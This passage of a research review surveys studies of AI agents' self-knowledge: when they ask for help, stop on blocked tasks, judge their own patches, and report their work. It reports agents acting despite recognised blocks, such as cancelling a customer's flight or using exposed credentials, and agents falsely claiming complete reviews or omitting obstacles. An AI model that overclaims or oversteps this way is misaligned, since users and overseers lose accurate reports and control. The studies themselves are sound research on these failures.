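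The harness sets the cut-off using conformal prediction. The researchers collected 400 example situations with a known right step and recorded the probability that the model gave to that step. For a target success rate of 90%, the cut-off is roughly the value that the right step reaches in 90% of the examples. If the cut-off is 0.25 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks because both are above the cut-off. If the model gives them 0.80 and 0.15, the robot picks up the plastic bowl because only that option is above the cut-off.

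The right step will then be among the remaining options about 90% of the time in new situations drawn from the same distribution as the examples, no matter how inaccurate the model's confidence is. If the person always chooses correctly and the robot carries out the step properly, the robot reaches its target success rate. Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to multi-step plans by calibrating on the step where the model was least confident in the right option.

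If the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, the cut-off has to be low, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. Better self-knowledge therefore reduces the number of questions in KnowNo, while the harness maintains the success rate. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the baseline methods. It would be harder to apply to HiL-Bench, where agents first have to notice that there is a choice to make.

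### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. According to Cosmic JS, a software company, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

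Few of these stops resemble the situations in HiL-Bench. When Claude Code stopped itself, it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. It more often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to get diagnostic information or test results (21%). A model sorted the stops into these categories because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

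Anthropic sees the fact that Claude asks questions more often on complex goals as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Complex requests probably also omit more details, so an agent could ask more questions about them without estimating its own ability.

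The study does not report whether sessions with questions turned out better than similar sessions without them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both the models and the way people used them may have changed over those months, so these figures don't show whether the agent's questions helped.

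## Stopping when a task cannot be done: the paired-task experiment

In HiL-Bench, someone always had the missing answer. Other tasks can't be finished no matter whom the agent asks, and the agent should then stop and explain why. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, a paper by Salesforce researchers, tests whether agents do this. As an example of what can go wrong, it cites OpenAI's account of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

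### Pairing each task with a blocked version

The researchers altered feasible tasks so that completing them was no longer possible or justified. In one altered task, the agent is told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. It should report this and stop. In the feasible version, it should recover the records.

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line, and from the retail part of τ²-bench. Each benchmark supplied 96 blocked tasks of three types.

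| Type | What blocks the task | When the evidence appears | Retail example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Something necessary is missing or unsupported | At the start | A customer wants to exchange an item that isn't in the order |
| Ambiguous | The requirements conflict or are incomplete | In the request | A customer wants to modify an item but keep the order cancellable |
| Trap | Something that looks usable hides a problem | After work begins | The order turns out to belong to someone else |

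An agent could do well by always refusing if every test task were blocked, or by never stopping if every task were feasible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 263 pairs of tasks, each with a feasible and a blocked version, and giving credit only when an agent handles both correctly. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *q* gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is zero if it always acts or always refuses and is never more than 25%.

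### What counts as a proper stop

The Salesforce researchers score a blocked task in steps. On the eleven-record task, the agent must first recognize that the other six records never existed, and it must not fabricate a recovery. It must then formally abandon the task, which on Terminal-Bench means writing a file called infeasible.md, and give the correct reason. In the retail tasks, it must stop after seeing the decisive evidence and before making any forbidden change.

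A stop also counts only if the agent wrote it. In one test, the researchers let the harness write the file based on the state of the environment. The harness produced correct-looking stops on 53 of the 64 blocked tasks (82.8%), but the authorship rule reduced the score to zero because the agent had written none of them.

That rule makes sense for measuring the agent's judgment, but a user may not care who wrote the file. If a harness can reliably detect blocks, it could make the agent's judgment unnecessary, as Wang's external router did for weak subjects. The 82.8% alone doesn't establish that a harness can detect blocks reliably, because one that abandoned every task would score 100% on the blocked ones.

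### Recognising a block without stopping properly

With instructions on how to abandon a task, but before any search for a better harness, the agent identified the block on 54 of the 64 Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%). It met all the conditions on only 26 (40.6%), fewer than half of the tasks where it had identified the block.

This resembles the knowing-doing gap in tool use, but here the agent described the problem in its own trace, while the tool studies needed a trained probe to extract the signal. Not all of the 28 tasks in the gap show an agent continuing despite the problem, since a run also failed if the agent stopped but gave the wrong reason. Fixed rules searched the trace for signs of recognition, and they might credit an agent that mentioned the problem without concluding that it made the task impossible.

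The Salesforce result comes from one model, GPT-5.5, but AgentAbstain found a similar pattern in 17 models. On average, they passed 80.6% of the feasible tasks and 59.1% of the blocked ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-5.5. In 74% of the failures where the block appeared during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

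Liu and colleagues found that a model that completed the feasible version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the blocked version, with an average correlation of −0.10. This counts against the view that restraint comes automatically with capability, although newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors.

Some later models still judge better than they act. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait, and the models answered correctly 94% to 98% of the time. In other cases, the models had to investigate for themselves and then take no action, and they succeeded 59% to 66% of the time. They could fail these cases either by acting or by stopping before they had finished investigating.

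### Searching for a better harness

The Salesforce researchers then tried to improve the agent's behaviour by changing only its harness. In each of eight rounds, a second instance of GPT-5.5 read the records of earlier runs and proposed three revised harnesses, with changes to prompts, checks, control flow or tool descriptions. The best of the three replaced the current harness if it scored higher.

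They ran two separate searches on each benchmark. One rewarded only proper stops on blocked tasks. The other also rewarded completed feasible tasks, with equal credit for each. These are the results on the tasks used to choose the harnesses:

| Benchmark | What the search rewarded | Proper stops, before | Proper stops, after | Feasible tasks completed, before | Feasible tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
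| Terminal-Bench | Stops only | 45.3% | 93.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Terminal-Bench | Both | 53.1% | 76.6% | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Retail | Stops only | 42.2% | 60.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Retail | Both | 40.6% | 51.6% | 40.6% | 62.5% |

The rise to 93.8% came from both recognising more blocks and handling a larger share of them properly. The reported gaps imply that the agent identified 43 blocks before the search and handled 29 of them properly. Afterwards, it identified 62 and handled 60 properly. If it had still handled only two-thirds of the blocks it identified, better recognition would have raised the number handled properly to about 42.

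In the Terminal-Bench search that rewarded both sides, the first round raised the combined score from 54.2% to 72.0%. The winning harness had a revised system prompt and a new feasibility check before exit, and no longer had a self-verification step. Seven more rounds added less than three points. The first-round gain fits the suggestion from the contract experiment that agents act on their doubts more often when the harness prompts them to state those doubts. But the retail harness required a visible feasibility assessment from the start, and the agent still handled only about 40% of the blocks properly.

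All these scores are probably somewhat too high. Each candidate attempted each task once, and an agent's result can vary from run to run, so choosing the best of many candidates favours lucky ones.

### The cost on new tasks

The researchers next tried the retail harnesses on 32 new blocked tasks and their 32 feasible counterparts:

| Harness | Proper stops | Feasible tasks completed | Needless stops on feasible tasks |
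|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 8 (25.0%) | 19 (59.4%) | 0 |
| Chosen for stops only | 8 (25.0%) | 9 (28.1%) | 0 |
| Chosen for both | 10 (31.3%) | 19 (59.4%) | 0 |

Rewarding the agent only for stopping did not improve its performance on new blocked tasks and halved its success on feasible ones. It never stopped needlessly on the feasible tasks, so the extra failures came from work it attempted. The paper doesn't establish why, but the search may have kept changes that interfered with ordinary work because nothing in the reward penalised them. If so, a developer who watched only for excessive refusals would miss the problem.

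Rewarding both sides preserved the original success rate on feasible tasks. The two extra proper stops are too few to show a real improvement, especially with one run per task.

On Terminal-Bench, the researchers didn't fully test the chosen harnesses on new blocked tasks, so it is unknown whether the 93.8% would carry over. They ran each harness three times on 45 feasible tasks that the search had not used. The harness chosen for stops completed 55.6% and stopped needlessly on 4.4%. The harness chosen for both stops and completions completed 63.7% and stopped needlessly on 0.7%. On the 17 of these tasks that had no blocked versions, though, the second harness completed 58.8%, while its initial version completed 64.7% in a single run. Rewarding both stops and completions therefore prevented most of the drop in completed tasks, but perhaps not all of it.

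Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often blocked tasks occur, which these benchmarks don't measure. Suppose the Terminal-Bench scores for proper stops hold up on new tasks, and a proper stop is worth as much as a completed task. The harness chosen for stops gains 17.2 points on blocked tasks over the harness chosen for both, and loses 8.1 points on feasible ones. If a share *b* of all tasks is blocked, it comes out ahead only when

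17.2 × b > 8.1 × (1 − b)

which requires *b* to be above about 32%. That seems high for ordinary work.

Stopping also saves computation. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. Across nine models, runs that carried on used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it carried on and 1,300 when it stopped. It wrongly carried on in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate of the nine models, and the highest rate was 73.9%. Better stopping may not reduce token use by these ratios, because the tasks a model recognises as impossible may be ones it would have abandoned or failed quickly anyway.

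In that study, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued 57.8% of the time when it worked alone, but only 2.6% of the time when it planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools before work begins. The low rate doesn't show how often the two models would refuse feasible tasks, a check that the Salesforce task pairs provide.

### Better judgments without better stops

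The Salesforce researchers also asked the agent, separately from its work, how likely it was that each task could be done. On the new retail tasks, the harness chosen for stops raised the AUROC of these estimates from 0.631 to 0.858. The agent was now much better at telling feasible tasks from blocked ones when asked, but it still made only 8 proper stops out of 32. The harness chosen for both had greatly improved behaviour on the search tasks, but on Terminal-Bench it barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.890 to 0.880. Either the agent's estimates or its behaviour can therefore improve without a matching improvement in the other.

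Asking the agent to reconsider had mixed effects. In retail, one neutral request corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and overturned 2.5% of its right ones. On Terminal-Bench, no run that had missed a stop stopped properly after the request, and 13.1% of the runs that had stopped failed the measure used afterward, which was stricter than the one used before. GPT-5.5 also graded the retail agent's recognition and reasons, so the grader may share some of the agent's mistakes.

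Traps remained the hardest blocks. On a looser score that doesn't require the right reason for stopping, the harnesses chosen for both sides stopped on 4 of 9 traps in the Terminal-Bench search set and 5 of 21 in retail, compared with about two-thirds or more of the other blocks. None of the three harnesses stopped successfully on any of 11 new retail traps. This is a problem for long autonomous work, where agents get much of the evidence after they have started.

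In AgentAbstain, the type of problem predicted difficulty better than its timing, so late evidence may not be the cause. Models did worst when sources conflicted, getting 28% of those pairs right, and best when a necessary tool was missing, at 67%. The retail traps include conflicts between records, such as an order and a profile that name different owners, so they may be hard for the same reason.

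### Can the task be done, or can this agent do it?

The Salesforce researchers distinguish between whether a task can be done at all and whether a particular agent can do it. For example, no agent can recover eleven records if only five existed. A feasible task may still be too hard for GPT-5.5, but the scoring counts an attempt as the right decision.

The experiment therefore gives no credit for the self-knowledge that the contract experiment rewarded. With the initial retail harness, the agent failed 13 of the 32 new feasible tasks. If it had foreseen those failures and declined the tasks, it would have completed no more tasks, and the experiment would have counted 13 needless stops. Under the contract experiment's terms, the same refusals would have saved it $13.

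The results are therefore mainly evidence about control. They show that an agent can describe a decisive obstacle and still fail to respond properly, even when the obstacle is a plain fact about the task. An agent's doubts about its own ability are usually less clear-cut, so there is little reason to assume it would act on them more reliably.

Self-knowledge does matter when an agent has to work out for itself whether a task is possible. If it searches for eleven records and finds five, the rest may not exist or it may have searched badly. Let *r* be the probability, before the search, that all eleven exist, and *s* the chance that the agent would find them all if they did. After a search that comes up short, the probability that they all exist is

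r(1 − s) / (r(1 − s) + 1 − r)

With *r* at 0.9, this probability is about 31% for an agent that finds everything 95% of the time and 82% for one that does so half the time. The weaker agent should therefore keep looking or ask for help when the stronger one has good reason to stop. If the weaker agent overestimates its skill at searching, it will declare a feasible task impossible. In the paired-task experiment, such mistakes count as needless stops but aren't separated from those with other causes.

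## Checking its own work: coding agents that review their patches

An agent can check its work before handing it over, but the check is useful only if the agent judges good work differently from bad work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. In an ordinary review, the models rated 72% of the failing patches at least 70% likely to be correct.

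### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, the collection of coding issues that also supplied half of HiL-Bench. Solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running the same model, which had not worked on the solution, estimated the chance of success.

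Before the work began, the estimator saw only the issue and the repository. Partway through, it read the author's steps so far, and at the end it read the finished patch. It could search and read files at every stage, but it could not run the tests, because their results would have revealed the answer.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after reading the patch |
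|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The forecasts also separated successes from failures poorly. The table below gives the AUROC at each stage, with the paper's 95% intervals. The last column is for a reviewer instructed to look for bugs.

| Model | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
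| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the score for guessing. The best Brier score in the study is 0.26, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% for every patch.

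All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before starting work than after reading the patch, even though they had more information by then. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. They may be right, but the intervals overlap heavily, and three unrelated models would all show a difference in this direction by chance one time in eight.

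### Falling confidence midway

Confidence fell as the work progressed. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average forecast dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up below its real success rate. (The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study had grown more confident as they worked.)

This doubt grew in successful runs as well as failed ones, so it was little use for predicting failure. Average confidence in the two groups never differed by more than five points. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. A harness that abandoned the runs with the steepest falls would have discarded a disproportionate share of the successful ones.

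Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. But it solved only 22 tasks, and by a rough calculation the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from 0.50 to 0.78.

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to search for flaws in the patch before giving its estimate, instead of judging whether the patch was correct.

One of the tasks was to fix a search identifier in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added a single field to the list that the search fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer noticed that the catalogue handled similar identifiers the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that the code preparing the results would leave out the new field, so users would never see it. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed.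 The bug-finding reviewer also makes mistakes. It gave 85% to a different patch, described at the start of the paper, that failed.

Average forecasts of success fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. When most patches fail, a reviewer that lowers its estimates becomes better calibrated whether or not it has found real bugs. To test whether the reviewers had found real bugs, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for good patches and for bad ones.

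| Model | Fall for patches that passed | Fall for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the bug-finding instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount. A harness can do that with less compute by using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success rates. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. Neither the instruction nor Platt scaling made GPT's forecasts more useful for identifying bad patches.

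Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the reviewers were finding real faults. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a larger study might not find it. The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. The extra cost is small if the review prevents a bad release, but wasted if a fitted curve could adjust the estimates just as well.

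Using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem either. In a test with 25 tasks, every reviewer was overconfident, whichever model had written the patch. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which was partly justified because GPT's patches passed more often. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

These experiments measured only the reviewers' estimates. Nobody revised or rejected a patch based on those estimates, so the experiments can't show how much a better reviewer would improve the finished work.

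### Confidence as a reason to try again

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a "metacognitive harness" that uses a model's confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or try again. They tested it on single questions, not long agent runs.

The harness works as follows:

1. The model sees the question and rates its chance of knowing how to solve it, without doing any working.
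2. It solves the question, then rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. A small classifier turns the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability is high enough, the harness accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise, the model tries a different approach, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers, confidence ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working.
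5. If there are several attempts, a fresh instance of the model reads them all and picks one. It doesn't see the confidence ratings.

One question asked for the present-day Vietnamese province where a Ming dynasty general suffered his first major defeat. The model rated its confidence at 0.30 before solving and 0.18 afterwards, so the harness ran more attempts. The four attempts produced four different provinces, and the final step picked the right one.

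The researchers trained the classifier on 100 separate questions and tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on HLE-Verified, a set of expert-level science questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on R-Bench-V, which requires reasoning about images. They also compared it with other ways of spending more computation on the same 1,859 questions:

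| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing: a prompt such as "Wait" makes the model reason for longer | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, with a separate scoring model choosing | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, which a language model combines | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
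| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness beat the best alternative by 3.2 points at a little over half the cost. The costs are only a rough guide, since on HLE-Verified, Self-Refine unexpectedly cost less per question than a single attempt. On the programming problems, the harness beat combining four attempts by only 0.9 points (three or four problems out of 388), so it mainly saved money there.

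This comparison doesn't isolate the value of confidence. The harness also gives the model feedback between attempts and makes the final step choose an existing answer instead of writing a new one. A fairer test keeps all of that and retries at random, with the same average number of attempts. Cao and colleagues ran it on 100 questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
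| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.0 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Retries at random | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Only the rating after solving | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| Only the rating before solving | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Hand-written rule instead of the classifier | 42.0% | 2.40 |
| Retries that show the earlier working | 40.0% | 3.09 |

Choosing the retries by confidence scored 1.3 points higher than choosing them at random, a difference of about one question. The 95% interval for the full harness is 37% to 57%, so the test can't rank most of these versions. The paper concludes that the gain doesn't come simply from more attempts, but this table covers too few questions to establish that.

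The confidence ratings helped identify correct answers. When the harness accepted a first answer, it was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the harness stopped at random. Retrying helped most on the questions with the lowest confidence, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. On those with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

But the ratings depended mostly on the question, not the attempt. They varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question, and choosing the most confident of four attempts scored 44%, no better than a single attempt. The model could tell which questions it was likely to find hard, but not which of its answers were wrong, which is what a coding agent needs to do when it reviews a single patch.

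The method may not suit many other models. Of the nine that Cao and colleagues examined, only Sonnet 4.6 met all their standards for discrimination and calibration. Six others ranked their answers usefully but gave confidence scores that were far off, an error the classifier could largely correct. Cao and colleagues tried the full harness only with Sonnet 4.6, whose confidence after solving had an AUROC of 0.745. If long coding tasks lower the AUROC to near 0.5, as in Kaddour and colleagues' study, retrying on low confidence would do little better than retrying at random.

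### Can a model correct itself unaided?

Both studies bear on an older dispute about whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes without outside feedback, such as a failed test. Self-Refine (2023) is among the papers arguing that it can. Kaddour and colleagues summarise the sceptical findings. Huang and others reported in 2023 that models struggled to correct their reasoning unaided and often did worse after trying. In 2024, Stechly and others found that self-criticism made performance on planning tasks collapse, and a survey by Kamoi and others concluded that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers helps only on certain tasks.

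A little arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. A review then fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × s

so the review helps only if f / s is greater than a / (1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it is right only 16% of the time, as on the low-confidence questions in Cao and colleagues' study, it can spoil right answers at five times the rate at which it fixes wrong ones and still come out ahead. Reviewing everything therefore gets riskier as a model improves, unless its reviews improve too. This is a good argument for self-knowledge, because a model that can pick out its doubtful answers can leave the others alone.

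The newer results weaken the sceptics' case but don't settle the question. In the comparison above, Self-Refine raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4 points with no outside feedback, and by 6.3 points on programming, so the flat claim that models can't improve their answers unaided no longer holds. However, making the same model reason for longer raised accuracy by 3.2 points, so much of the gain may have come from extra thinking rather than from spotting errors. The comparison also included no planning tasks, where self-criticism had done the most damage.

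Coding agents can usually get outside feedback by running tests, so self-assessment matters for whatever the tests don't cover. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done. The test results were correct, but the job was unfinished because the agent had pushed to the main repository, while the request it was supposed to update was linked to a contributor's separate copy.

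### Final reports that hide gaps

An agent's final report is its last chance to disclose a problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take that chance. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or turning 519 documents into a planning brief. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

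The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A language model then compared the final report with the list of unopened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, to see what incomplete reviews would miss. These are the results for 1,140 runs by 12 models:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
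| The agent opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

When agents left files unopened, their reports were misleading 80.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no less likely to give misleading reports than weaker ones in the same family. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

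How many defects the agents caught depended on how much they read. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. The false claims didn't cause the misses. The candid agents missed the most, partly because many of them were reviewing mathematical proofs, where the planted errors were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete, so they could look further.

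In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents reviewed more thoroughly when the harness made them delegate parts of the review to subagents than when it made them work alone. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The paper emphasises that a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading with delegation (93.8%, compared with 80.7%). As a share of all reviews, however, misleading ones fell from about 46% to 30%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

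Other measurements depend more on opinion. In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, at least one of three judges found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three agreed on it in only 12.9%. OverclaimBench avoids much of this disagreement by checking agents' reports against a log of what they opened.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor honesty?

The results on OverclaimBench look more like dishonesty than poor self-knowledge. An agent can wrongly predict that its patch will pass because the outcome is uncertain, but when it claims to have read a file it never opened, it already has a record of which files it opened.

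Miscounting is unlikely to explain the false claims. An agent that had lost track of a few files would make such claims mostly when it had nearly finished, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The agents may still have written "I reviewed every file" out of habit, without checking their records, which would produce the same pattern. One way to tell would be to ask an agent afterwards which files it had opened. If it answered correctly, it had the knowledge and failed to report it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately didn't ask, to avoid making the agents suspect a test.

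Either failure could come from training that rewards the appearance of success. If graders prefer confident summaries to ones that admit gaps, a model learns to write confident summaries, whether or not it keeps track of the gaps. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had tried to fix an earlier model's false claims (o3's) by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

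Some false reports do look like honest mistakes. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong place had no evident reason to think it had failed. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which the agents misled themselves. On one benchmark, they tried different configurations and judged whether each improved the result. They claimed improvements several times more often than improvements occurred, mostly because random variation between runs was larger than the effect of most changes. They then based 194 of 324 follow-up experiments on gains that weren't real, which an agent that was only trying to impress a reader would have no reason to do.

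OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception" and treats them as a failure of honesty.

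The remedy gives some support to that label. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. Instructions can't supply missing facts about a run, so in many of these cases the agent must have had enough information to report the obstacle. But the instructions may have worked by making the agent look back over its run, which would mean they improved its monitoring as well as its candour.

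A harness can address some gaps regardless of which explanation is right. Any harness that records tool calls has the kind of log that Smyth and colleagues used to catch false claims, so ordinary software could attach a list of unopened files to every review.

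## Starting again when confidence is low: deep-research agents

The coding agents could barely tell good patches from bad ones, even when they could see the finished patch. Agents that answer questions by searching the web judge their finished work much better, so a harness can use their confidence to decide which runs to repeat. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that this confidence becomes informative only at the very end of a run.

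### Good judgment at the finish, little before it

The study covers deep research, in which an agent searches and reads web pages, often for dozens of steps, to find one answer. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, made eight attempts at each of 646 questions. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp's answers are hard to find on the web. An agent could make up to 80 tool calls and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words.

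At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues compared the final confidence from one run with ten measures based on eight runs, most of them measures of how far the answers agreed. For the two models they checked, final confidence predicted whether the answer was correct better than any of the ten on both BrowseComp sets, but agreement was the better predictor on Humanity's Last Exam. Final confidence was also weaker there, with an average AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.89 on BrowseComp. A likely reason is that a BrowseComp question lists several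 clues, so an agent can check a candidate answer against each one. A coding agent that can't run the hidden tests has no similar list to check its code against.

The weak halfway result may depend partly on what the agents were asked. With the main prompt, they estimated how likely the next step was to produce relevant information, which a search can do even in a run that ultimately fails. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model on two benchmarks, and the signal again stayed weak until late in the run. But with those prompts, agents estimated whether the current line of search would lead to the right answer. An agent that expected to drop a bad lead and find a better one could correctly give a low number and still succeed. Li and colleagues never asked agents for their overall chance of success, including by switching to a different line of search.

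### Changing direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, at 70% and 65% confidence, then for headmasters who had taught Nobel laureates, at 60%. It then combined the two clues at 55%, its lowest score, and found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. The early scores were for searches that the agent later dropped, so they did little to predict how the run would end.

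The researchers detected switches by searching the records for 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs that humans had also labeled, the patterns almost never flagged a false switch but missed about a quarter of the real ones. The researchers found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The figures were 69.7% and 4.7 for BrowseComp-zh, and 36.9% and 1.3 for Humanity's Last Exam.

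In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could explain this difference if they cause more switching and also make outcomes harder to predict. To test this, Li and colleagues grouped BrowseComp questions by how many of one model's eight attempts succeeded. AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

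This doesn't establish that switching is the cause. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so its confidence might have become a better guide anyway. Comparing these steps with steps at the same distance from the end in runs that never switched would help separate the two explanations. Humanity's Last Exam also fits the switching explanation poorly, because most runs there contained no detected switch and early confidence was still a poor guide.

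Terminal tasks fit the explanation better. An agent that only reads web pages can drop a lead at no lasting cost, but one that works through a command line changes files as it goes, and its early mistakes constrain what it can do later. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Li and colleagues found switches in only half the runs, with an average of 2.1, and confidence was more informative halfway through:

| Model | Research, halfway | Research, at the end | Terminal, halfway | Terminal, at the end |
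|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

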